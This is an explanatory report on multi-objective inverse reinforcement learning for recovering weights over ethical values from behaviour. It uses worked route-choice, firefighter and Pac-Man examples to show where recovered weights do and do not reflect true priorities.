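# Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning for recovering weights over ethical values

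## The problem of reading value weights from behaviour

Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning is a group of machine learning methods for inferring, from a record of what someone did, how much each of several goals counted in their choices. When the goals are ethical values, such as safety, fairness or sustainability, the output is one numerical weight per value, and together the weights are meant to describe the person's priorities. The observer has a score for how well each option serves each value, and looks for the weights on those scores that would make the person's actual choices the best ones available.

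People may be unable to state their own weights, so asking them directly may not be a good alternative to inferring the weights from behaviour. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that setting weights means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between real alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down exactly what trade-offs they were making. Similarly, most commuters can choose between two routes to work, but few could say how many minutes a litre of fuel is worth to them. Weights over ethical values are probably no easier to state.

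### Two routes

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a driver who can reach a destination by two routes and cares about two values, efficiency and sustainability. Efficiency is negative travel time and sustainability is negative fuel cost, so scores closer to zero are better. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre. Route 2 is a highway trip that takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel.

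| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 |

Suppose this driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. Route 1 then totals 2 × (-1.8) + (-2.0) = -5.6, and route 2 totals 2 × (-2.1) + (-1.2) = -5.4. Route 2 scores higher even though route 1 is more efficient. Compared with route 1, route 2 loses 0.3 on efficiency, which the weight doubles to 0.6, but gains 0.8 on sustainability. An observer who saw the driver take the greener route and inferred that sustainability had the larger weight would be wrong.

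In the inverse version of this example, the observer sees the driver take route 2 and knows the scores but not the weights. The choice makes sense if 0.8 times the sustainability weight exceeds 0.3 times the efficiency weight, so efficiency must weigh less than 8/3 (about 2.67) times as much as sustainability. A single choice gives only this upper bound, so efficiency-to-sustainability ratios of 2, 1/2 and 0 are all consistent with it.

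The weights also depend on the units. If the observer measured travel time in units half as long, every efficiency score would double, and the same driver would come out with weights of 1 and 1. So "efficiency is twice as important" only means something relative to the scales used for scoring, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues themselves warn that such weights need careful interpretation. A weight is much like a price per unit. In an example that Roijers and colleagues use, a mining company's objectives are kilos of different minerals and the weights are the prices per kilo.

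### From one choice to many

A drive is a sequence of choices, one at each junction. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, called states; a set of actions; the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; a starting state, which may be random; and a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the driver got there. In the road version of the example, each state is a road segment and each action is a choice of the next segment, so the action fully determines the next state. In other settings, the next state may depend heavily on chance. For instance, breaking a rule can lead to one state if someone notices and punishes it, and to another if nobody does.

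A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An example is "always turn onto the larger road". A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as Tuesday's drive to work, segment by segment. Demonstrations are the trajectories of the person whose weights the observer wants to recover.

In an ordinary Markov decision process the reward is a single number. In the multi-objective version it is a vector, a list with one number per value. Driving down a congested street might score -0.2 on efficiency and -0.4 on sustainability. The function that produces one entry of the list is a value reward: it scores each action in each state by how well it serves one value. Summed along a trajectory, the value rewards give scores like those in the table. Averaged over all the trajectories that a policy produces, these sums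 are the policy's value returns. A driver who takes route 1 on half of all days and route 2 on the other half has value returns of -1.95 and -1.6. (Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, so that the near future counts for more. The route example leaves this out.)

Linear scalarization is the step that turns the list back into one number, by a weighted sum:

R(s,a) = w1 R1(s,a) + ... + wm Rm(s,a)

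Here s is the state, a is the action and m is the number of values. R1 to Rm are the value rewards, and w1 to wm are their weights. By convention, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Any set of non-negative weights that are not all zero can be rescaled to add up to 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of options. For example, weights of 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 2/3 and 1/3.

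With a weighted sum, weighting each road segment and then adding up the segments gives the same total as adding up the segments and then weighting. Once the weights are known, a problem with many values therefore becomes an ordinary one with a single reward, which standard algorithms can solve. This explains much of the formula's popularity, but it is not evidence that people's values trade off in this way.

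### What any weights could explain

Some routes can be compared without weights. A route that scored -2.2 and -2.1 would be worse than both of the driver's routes on both values, so nobody who cared only about those values would have a reason to take it. The policies that remain after all such eliminations form the Pareto front, where no policy can be improved on one value without doing worse on another. Routes 1 and 2 are both on it.

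A third route that scores -2.0 on efficiency and -1.8 on sustainability is also on the Pareto front, since it is greener than route 1 and faster than route 2. It beats route 1 only if sustainability weighs more than efficiency, and it beats route 2 only if efficiency weighs more than six times as much as sustainability. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no weights make it the best choice. The convex coverage set is the part of the Pareto front that is optimal for at least one choice of weights, and here it contains only routes 1 and 2. An observer who assumes a weighted sum and sees someone take the third route has to attribute the choice to a mistake, or to something that the scores or the sum leave out.

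*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Pareto front can change if policies may involve chance. If the driver alternates between routes 1 and 2, the averages are -1.95 and -1.6, which beat the third route on both values and remove it from the Pareto front. More generally, random mixtures of policies from the convex coverage set can match or beat any other policy. Mixing seems fine for a daily commute, but Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

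They also warn engineers that doubling a weight need not double the result. In the route example, with the sustainability weight held at 1, raising the efficiency weight from 1 to 2.6 does not change the driver's route. The driver switches only when the weight is just below 2.7. This is a nuisance for someone designing a machine, but it is worse for someone trying to infer the weights from behaviour, because wide ranges of weights produce exactly the same behaviour.

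### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward that observed behaviour appears to maximise. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) developed algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named two uses: acquiring a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

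Ng and Russell also found a problem that the field has faced since: many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to break ties, but nothing in the behaviour guarantees that the person's real reward is the one with the widest margin.

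This matters very little for the first of the two uses, as Abbeel and Ng showed. In their example of highway driving, a driver balances following distance, speed, lane changes and so on. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features like these, which is the equation above with features in place of value rewards. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose average feature totals (the counterpart of value returns) come close to the expert's. If two policies have the same totals on every feature, they have the same weighted total, whatever the weights are. So a learner that matches the expert's totals does as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without learning what that standard is. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

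In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately awful, and their algorithm managed to mimic every style. The weights it used along the way mostly look reasonable. For the "nice" style, collisions and driving off the road got negative weights, and the right lane got a larger positive weight than the other lanes. But in another style the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into any in the way. For that style, the weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.0094, compared with 0.8126 for the middle lane. This is harmless when the weights are only used to imitate the driving, but as a description of the driver it would mean a faint liking for crashes, when the driver was only meant to be indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory "makes no guarantee about any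 set of weights".

### When the features are values

The mathematics stays the same when "sustainability" replaces "middle lane" as a feature, but people now use the weights to describe a person's ethics, specifically how much of one value the person would give up for a given amount of another. That description can be false even when the weights reproduce everything the person has done.

In the two-route example, weights of 2 and 1 (efficiency first) and weights of 1 and 2 (sustainability first) both predict route 2, so a machine using either pair imitates the driver perfectly as long as the driver faces only that choice. Suppose a new road then opens that is 0.4 better than route 2 on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability. The new road scores higher under the first pair, and route 2 scores higher under the second. Having the wrong weights therefore does no harm if the goal is to reproduce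 the old commute, but it does if the goal is to learn the driver's priorities or to act for the driver somewhere new.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They argue for recovering weights partly because systems that only imitate people cannot explain their learned behaviour in terms of ethical principles. They tested their method on simulated agents whose weights they had set, so they could check the results. In one test, agents drove across a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai and chose routes by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method had direct access to each agent's policy, which provides more information than a sample of drives, and it reproduced the agents' routes exactly, but it did not recover their weights accurately. One agent had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The method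 returned averages of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, giving about 15 per cent of the total weight to a value the agent ignored. In the paper's other simulation, of a firefighter with two values, the recovered weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones, so the method can recover weights accurately, but reproducing an agent's behaviour exactly is not evidence that it has done so.

Research that combines multiple objectives with IRL is fairly new. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews attempts, published before January 2024, to produce ethical behaviour with reinforcement learning. It lists thirteen papers that use several rewards at once and seven that use IRL or a variant, and only one paper appears on both lists.

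All of this assumes that the observer already has the value rewards, which are themselves hard to obtain. Fairness at work could mean balanced give and take or an equal split of the workload. The same conduct would score differently under the two readings, and the recovered weight on "fairness" could differ as well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone concerned roughly agrees on what each value means. Their full method first learns the value rewards from expert judgements of how much better one trajectory serves a given value than another. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn their rewards from demonstrations by different experts, so a weight there can represent how much one expert's example counts instead of how much a named value counts. Unless stated otherwise, this report treats the value rewards as given and only the weights as unknown.

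## Computing the weights from demonstrations

Once the value rewards are available, finding the weights is a search. Most methods guess some weights, work out how someone with those weights would behave, compare the value returns of that behaviour with the demonstrator's, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat. The methods differ mainly in whether they assume that someone with given weights always takes the best option or only tends to.

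Suppose the driver from the route example now takes route 2 on 55 per cent of days and route 1 on the others. The driver's value returns are then 0.45 × (-1.8) + 0.55 × (-2.1) = -1.965 for efficiency, and 0.45 × (-2.0) + 0.55 × (-1.2) = -1.56 for sustainability.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng use the stricter assumption: at each pass, their algorithm looks for the best policy under the current weights. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025), which adapts the algorithm for quantum computers, restates its steps. In outline they are:

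1. Average the demonstrator's feature totals over the recorded trajectories.
2. Pick any policy and compute its totals.
3. Find the weights that put the demonstrator furthest ahead of the policies tried so far, judging by the policy that comes closest. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger lead.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.
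5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny lead. Some mixture of the policies on the list then comes close to the demonstrator's totals.

In the route example, the algorithm can start with route 1. The driver's averages differ from route 1's scores by -0.165 on efficiency and +0.44 on sustainability. The weights that put the driver furthest ahead of route 1 point in the same direction, with about -0.35 for efficiency and 0.94 for sustainability. Route 2 is the best policy for those weights, so the algorithm adds it to the list. The driver's averages lie on the straight line between the two routes, so no weights put the driver ahead of both, and the search ends. A 45:55 mixture of the routes matches the driver's averages exactly, but the only weights the algorithm used to find it are negative on efficiency and so describe someone who prefers slow routes.

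Assuming perfect choice also discards information about how often the driver takes each route. A driver who always takes the best route will use both only if they tie, and they tie only if efficiency weighs exactly 8/3 times as much as sustainability. The inferred ratio would therefore be the same whether the driver took route 2 on 5 per cent of days or 95 per cent.

None of this matters for imitation, which only requires feature totals to match, and a near match is enough. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows that if two policies' feature totals are within a distance ε of each other, their weighted totals also differ by at most ε, for any weights whose squares add up to at most 1. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) objects that this relies on a hidden assumption about feature scaling. If the observer records daily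 travel time in hours, a mismatch of 0.1 looks tiny but amounts to six minutes, and a driver who cares about minutes has a weight on hours far larger than 1, which the bound doesn't cover. The objection seems more serious for values than for driving features, because whoever designs a "fairness" score decides how large a point is, while hours and minutes have a fixed conversion.

Another gap is that several policies can have the same totals, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. With two values and four or more routes, many mixtures of routes usually have the same two averages, and matching the totals gives no reason to prefer one of them.

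### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a reason. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which means the most evenly spread one. Any other choice would favour some trajectories on grounds that the totals don't support. When the next state depends only on the action, as on a road network, the most evenly spread distribution always has this form:

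P(τ) = exp(w1 V1(τ) + ... + wm Vm(τ)) / Z(w)

Here τ is a trajectory, V1(τ) to Vm(τ) are its total rewards under each of the m values, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of weighted total makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Trajectories with lower weighted totals still occur, and those with equal weighted totals are equally likely.

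This model suits people better than one that assumes perfect choices, because people are rarely consistent. Ziebart and his colleagues developed it for real driving records, including more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whereas most later tests used simulated demonstrators. However, the features were road characteristics such as type and number of lanes. Nobody knew the drivers' true weights, so researchers could test how well the model predicted routes but not whether its weights were right.

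To fit the model, the observer looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Write D1 to Dm for the demonstrated value returns. Taking the logarithm of the formula and averaging over the demonstrations gives the function to maximise:

L(w) = w1 D1 + ... + wm Dm - log Z(w)

The gradient says how L changes as each weight increases a little. For the first weight, the part before the minus sign contributes D1. The derivative of log Z(w) is the sum, over all trajectories, of V1(τ) exp(w1 V1(τ) + ... + wm Vm(τ)), divided by Z(w). But the exponential divided by Z(w) is just P(τ), so this sum is the average of V1(τ) under the model. Call it M1, the value return that the current weights predict. The result is very simple:

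gradient for w1 = D1 - M1

A value's weight should go up if the demonstrator collected more of that value than the current weights predict, and down if the demonstrator collected less. At the best fit, the predicted and demonstrated totals agree for every value. Matching these totals was also Abbeel and Ng's goal, but this model does so with one set of weights instead of a mixture of policies.

### One step on the route example

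With starting weights of 1 and 1, route 1 totals -3.8 and route 2 totals -3.3, so the model predicts route 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-0.5)), or 62 per cent. The driver actually takes it 55 per cent of the time.

| | Demonstrated | Predicted with weights 1 and 1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | -1.965 | -1.987 | +0.022 |
| Sustainability | -1.560 | -1.502 | -0.058 |

With the current weights, the model predicts greener and slower trips than the driver actually takes, so the gradient raises the weight on efficiency and lowers the weight on sustainability. Adding the gradient gives weights of 1.022 for efficiency and 0.942 for sustainability, and the model then predicts route 2 on 61 per cent of days. Further steps lower the prediction to 55 per cent, and the search stops at weights of about 1.12 and 0.67.

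The regular driver in the original example had weights of 2 and 1. Those weights also predict 55 per cent, but a search that starts at 1 and 1 never reaches them. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two totals, which is 0.8 times the sustainability weight minus 0.3 times the efficiency weight. Any weights that make this gap about 0.2 fit perfectly, and the search stops at the first such weights it reaches.

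Observing a different choice can determine the weights. Suppose route 1 is closed on some days, and the driver decides between route 2 and the new road that is 0.4 better on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability. If the driver takes the new road on 60 per cent of those days, the efficiency weight must exceed the sustainability weight by about 1. Together with the earlier condition, this gives an efficiency weight of about 2 and a sustainability weight of about 1.

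L(w) has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, proved that with updates of this kind, the quality of the fit converges to the best possible for the maximum-entropy model and two related methods. The steps have to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The proof doesn't guarantee that the weights approach the demonstrator's, and in the two-route example they don't.

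### What the size of the weights means

Weights of 2 and 1 are equivalent to 2/3 and 1/3 only for someone who always takes the best option. In the maximum-entropy model they predict different behaviour, as the first three rows of this table show:

| Efficiency weight | Sustainability weight | Ratio | Predicted share of route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 52% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 55% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 88% |
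| 1.12 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 55% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 55% |

With the ratio fixed at 2, larger weights make the driver more consistent. When the weights are small, the driver picks a route almost at random, and when they are very large, the driver almost always takes route 2. So the ratio of the fitted weights describes the person's priorities, and their overall size describes how reliably the person acts on them.

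With little data, these are easy to confuse. The driver in the last row doesn't care about efficiency and cares only weakly about sustainability, yet takes route 2 exactly as often as the driver with weights of 2 and 1. An observer who knows only that a driver takes route 2 55 per cent of the time can't tell whether that driver has nearly balanced reasons and chooses carefully, or has one reason and chooses carelessly.

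Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 is harmless only after the fit. If the observer forces them to add up to 1 during the search, the only weights that predict 55 per cent are about 0.545 and 0.455. The driver whose real ratio is 2 then gets a ratio of 1.2, because the fit can account for the driver's inconsistency only by bringing the weights closer together. Either leaving the overall size of the weights free or giving consistency its own parameter avoids this error.

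### From two routes to 1,200 situations

With two routes, Z(w) has two terms. A problem with seven possible actions at each of 50 steps has about 10^42 action sequences, too many to add up one by one. Kitaoka and Eto identify computing this sum as the main computational burden of the maximum-entropy model.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid it by working with visit counts, meaning how often a person is expected to take each action in each state. Multiplying every count by the corresponding value reward and adding up gives the value return, so the counts contain all that the gradient needs. Their procedure, Algorithm 2, is an adaptation of a method from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). That method uses a neural network in order to get away from weighted sums of hand-picked features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues return to the weighted sum, so their network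 for this task shrinks to one number per value. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with weights between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the demonstrator's visit counts.
3. Combine the value rewards into a single reward, using the current weights.
4. Compute the policy that the model predicts for that reward.
5. Compute that policy's visit counts.
6. For each value, multiply the differences between the two sets of counts by the value rewards and add them up. Move the weight by this amount times a step size, upwards if the demonstrator collected more of the value than predicted, and return to step 3.

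Step 4 uses soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At that step, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its reward. At earlier steps, it is proportional to the exponential of the action's value, which is its reward plus the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probability. A state's value is a smoothed maximum over the values of the actions available there (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). The averaging matters when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the trajectory formula, applied naively, would treat lucky outcomes as if the person had chosen them.

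### The firefighter test

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on a simulated firefighter in a burning high-rise building. The simulation has 1,200 states, which combine features such as fire intensity, the number of occupants and the firefighter's condition. The seven actions include evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment.

The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. Evacuating occupants scores 1.0 on proximity whenever there is anyone to evacuate, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows. Finding out more about the building when the firefighter knows little about it scores 1.0 on professionalism and -0.5 on proximity. An action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores -1.0 on both.

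The experimenters created simulated firefighters with six different pairs of weights and ran the algorithm ten times for each. They did this once with the true value rewards and once with value rewards learned from comparisons of trajectories. With the true value rewards, the average recovered weights matched the real ones to three decimal places. The table shows the results with the learned value rewards, along with the average value returns of the simulated firefighters in the first set of runs.

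| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Recovered weights | Professionalism return | Proximity return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0, 1.0 | 0.001, 1.000 | 4.262 | 3.509 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 4.398 | 3.417 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 4.532 | 3.275 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 4.639 | 3.154 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.201 | 4.777 | 3.045 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 4.891 | 2.910 |

No recovered weight is off by more than 0.002. The experiment also tested which trajectory in each of 1,000 random pairs scored higher under the true weights and under the recovered ones. The results agreed for more than 99 per cent of the pairs, even though the algorithm had learned only from the firefighters' policies and many of the random trajectories were poor. The 1,200 states probably help because they present many different trade-offs between the two values, as the closed road did for the driver.

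These results are very good, but the test was easy in two ways. One is that the firefighters behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes, because the experimenters generated their policies with the same soft value iteration that the algorithm uses in step 4. (In the paper's road-network test, the agents always took the best route.) So the firefighter test confirms that the algorithm can invert its own model of behaviour. Human firefighters may be inconsistent in different ways, for example by following habits or by panicking only when the fire is severe.

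The other is that, as in the road-network test, the algorithm worked from the demonstrators' true policies instead of recorded trajectories, so the visit counts in step 2 were exact. An observer of real people has to estimate them from a sample, and the route example suggests how much a small difference in that sample can matter. If the driver takes route 2 on 11 days out of 20, the share is 55 per cent. If it is 12 days, the share is 60 per cent, and the gap between the totals that the weights have to account for doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

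The firefighter figures allow a rough estimate of the same effect. The professionalism return rises by only about 0.63 between the first and last rows of the table. When the experimenters estimated such returns from 1,000 sampled trajectories of up to 50 actions each, the estimates had a spread of roughly 0.04. An error of that size in the return corresponds to an error of about 0.06 in the weight, some thirty times the largest error in the table. Most observers will never have that much data on one person.

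### Training across many weights in advance

The loop needs a new policy every time the weights change. In the firefighter simulation this is a quick calculation, but in a larger problem it can mean training a reinforcement learning agent from scratch at every pass. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) introduces dynamic weight-based preference inference, which does the training once in advance and then infers the weights directly.

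The method first trains one agent to behave well under many different weights. In each training run, the agent receives a randomly drawn set of weights as part of its input, and its reward is the corresponding weighted sum. (*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had earlier proposed a single network that covers many weights, for settings where the weights change over time.) The trained agent is then run under many sets of weights, and the total it achieves on each value is recorded. A second, much smaller network is trained on this large set of paired weights and totals to estimate the weights from the totals. Given a new demonstration, it returns an estimate in less than a second.

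Real demonstrators take unnecessary steps, so Lu and colleagues added such steps to three quarters of the training examples. Their method still assumes that the demonstrator is close to the best policy for some set of weights.

All the demonstrators in their tests were trained agents with known weights in three small grid worlds. The world closest to an ethical problem is a traffic game, in which the agent collects two items and can save time by walking on the road, at the risk of being hit by a car. The table shows the results for an agent that always plays safe. The two older methods, which run the loop and retrain for each new guess, are a projection method based on Abbeel and Ng's approach and a method that multiplies each weight by a factor depending on the difference between predicted and demonstrated returns.

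| | Saving steps | Collecting items | Obeying traffic rules | Avoiding collisions | Avoiding walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Projection method | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiplicative method | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The older methods did badly. One gave no weight to collisions for an agent that takes great care to avoid them, and the other put nearly all the weight on saving steps for an agent that takes the longest path. Lu and colleagues implemented both methods themselves, so these results are weaker evidence against them than they look. Their own method came close to the true weights, although it more than halved the small weight on traffic rules.

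The method did worse in a game where a second agent also collects items. One demonstrator had a weight of 0.30 on collecting red items itself and 0.30 on the other agent collecting them. From flawless demonstrations, the method returned 0.07 and 0.29, so it recovered the demonstrator's concern for the other agent but missed most of its interest in collecting red items itself.

In the simplest game, an agent chooses among ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. Lu and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy there, against 80 to 90 per cent for the older methods. An estimate counts as correct if it falls anywhere in the range of weights that leads to the right treasure, and some of these ranges are wide. Any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1.0 leads the agent to the last treasure, and the method returns 0.75 for all of them. It returns 0.42 for every weight from 0.34 to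 0.50.

These answers are the midpoints of the ranges because the small network learns by minimising its squared error. When many weights produce the same totals, the answer with the smallest average squared error is the average of those weights. A demonstrator with a weight of 0.95 is therefore estimated at 0.75, the middle of the training weights that produce the same totals. If the experimenters had drawn more of their training weights from near 1, the same behaviour would have produced a higher estimate. The choice of training weights therefore acts as an assumption about what people are like, and readers can't detect that assumption from the output.

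*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024), a later journal version, makes the imperfect demonstrations more realistic. The agent now sometimes takes its second- or third-best action, whereas the earlier version added wasted steps. The method also now handles negative weights, such as those of an agent that competes by keeping items from the other agent. Including all training, it took 50 to 95 per cent less time than the older methods, compared with 16 to 77 per cent less in 2023.

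The main accuracy measure for the traffic and item games also changed. In 2023 it included the distance between the inferred and true weights. In 2024 it was the difference between the value totals that the two sets of weights produce, and by that measure the error was 75 to 98 per cent lower than that of the older methods. Lu and colleagues argue that this measure is fairer because a tiny change in the weights can alter the agent's behaviour, while a large one may have no effect. The newer measure is reasonable for assessing imitation, but its results are weak evidence of how well the method recovers someone's priorities.

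*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) also trains one policy for many weights in advance. It then searches for the weights that make the actions in a person's demonstration most probable under that policy, rather than estimating the weights from totals with a second network. The maximum-entropy model uses the same criterion, which avoids the pull towards the middle of the training range. However, if several sets of weights make the actions equally probable, the search still returns only one of them.

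## Combining an ethical policy with a task policy

The methods described so far treat everything a person cares about as a value with an unknown weight. But a machine usually also has a task, and the reward for that task is often known. A delivery robot, for example, can be rewarded for each delivery. The only information about ethics may be examples of people behaving acceptably. For this case, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a task policy from the known reward and an ethical policy from the examples. A third component, the orchestrator, picks one of the two policies at every step.

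Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the ethical policy all the time, though it would be simpler, because people who are good at showing what to avoid may not be very good at the task. Some situations are also too dangerous or too expensive to demonstrate, so the machine has to learn from the task reward in those cases.

### Two policies for Pac-Man

Their test uses the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eats 97 dots for 10 points each and avoids two ghosts. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, getting caught loses 500, and every step loses 1. Two capsules make the ghosts "scared" briefly, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The ethical norm is "do not eat ghosts". This norm is arbitrary, but it conflicts with the score, as the test requires. The highest possible score is about 2,170 when Pac-Man eats ghosts and 1,370 when he doesn't.

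Ordinary reinforcement learning on the game score produced the task policy, which averaged 1675.86 points over 100 games. The ethical policy needed demonstrations, and these did not come from people. The experimenters trained an agent on the game score with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then replaced 3 per cent of its moves with random ones to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations. An IRL algorithm based on Abbeel and Ng's method fitted weights to four features of the game:

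| | Points in the game | Recovered weight × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.84 |
| Winning | 500 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | -970.59 |
| Losing | -500 | -234.34 |

The recovered reward gives eating ghosts a strongly negative weight, as it should. A policy trained on this reward ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1268.52 points.

The recovered reward isn't purely ethical, however. The demonstrator was also trying to win, so the reward includes dots, winning and losing. This helps to explain why the ethical policy plays so well. It is only about 100 points short of the maximum without ghosts, so the orchestrator has little left to gain. The proportions are also wrong. For the demonstrator, eating a ghost was at most twice as bad as winning was good, but in the recovered reward it is about 18 times as bad. (The same algorithm also got the proportions wrong when the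 experimenters tried it on the task policy's own games.)

This norm doesn't require IRL, because a programmer can write it down. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) derives it from two rules: eating a scared ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as a lack of benevolence. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a logic program that forbids any move that could lead to eating a scared ghost. With one version of this program, an agent ate about 0.045 ghosts per game over 1,000 games, which is close to the ethical policy's 0.03. Learning from demonstrations is more useful for norms that people follow but can't spell out, and the Pac-Man test doesn't include such a norm.

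### Choosing a policy at each step

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm for repeatedly choosing among options when the best one depends on the circumstances. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to find out which one pays best while playing them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives online advertising as an application. A website chooses an advertisement to suit the page and learns only whether the visitor clicked on that one.

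In the Pac-Man test, the two policies are the options. The circumstances, called the context, consist of a constant and Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost. For each policy, the orchestrator estimates a payoff of the form a + b × distance, so what it learns amounts to four numbers. It learns them by Thompson sampling:

1. For each policy, draw values of a and b at random from a bell curve centred on the current estimates.
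2. Use the drawn values to predict each policy's payoff at the current distance, and let the policy with the higher prediction choose the move.
3. Observe the payoff, and update the estimates for the policy that chose the move.

The bell curve is wide for a policy with a short record and narrows as the record grows. A policy that the orchestrator has rarely used will therefore sometimes get a high draw and be tried again. In matrix form, the estimates for a policy are B⁻¹f, where B starts as the identity matrix. Each time the orchestrator uses the policy, it adds the context times the payoff to f and the context times its own transpose to B. The spread of the bell curve is proportional to B⁻¹, which shrinks as B grows.

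An ordinary contextual bandit assumes that a choice doesn't affect the circumstances of the next one. That is reasonable for advertisements, since showing one to a visitor doesn't change who visits next, but in Pac-Man every move changes the next situation. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the future to the payoff:

payoff = λ (r_C + γ V_C(s')) + (1 - λ) (r_R + γ V_R(s'))

Here r_C is the recovered ethical reward for the move, r_R is its game score, and s' is the state it leads to. V_C(s') is the total ethical reward that the ethical policy would collect from that state onwards, and V_R(s') is the total score that the task policy would collect. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The user sets λ between 0 and 1 to control how much the ethical reward counts. At 0 the orchestrator should always use the task policy, and at 1 it should always use the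 ethical policy.

V_C estimates the future as if the ethical policy made every later move, and V_R as if the task policy did, but the orchestrator may alternate between them. For example, when a scared ghost is close, V_R includes the 200 points for eating it, even if the orchestrator is about to switch to the ethical policy and leave the ghost alone.

### A sudden change at 0.22

For each value of λ, the experimenters trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower (about two per game, according to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*) and almost none when λ was above 0.22.

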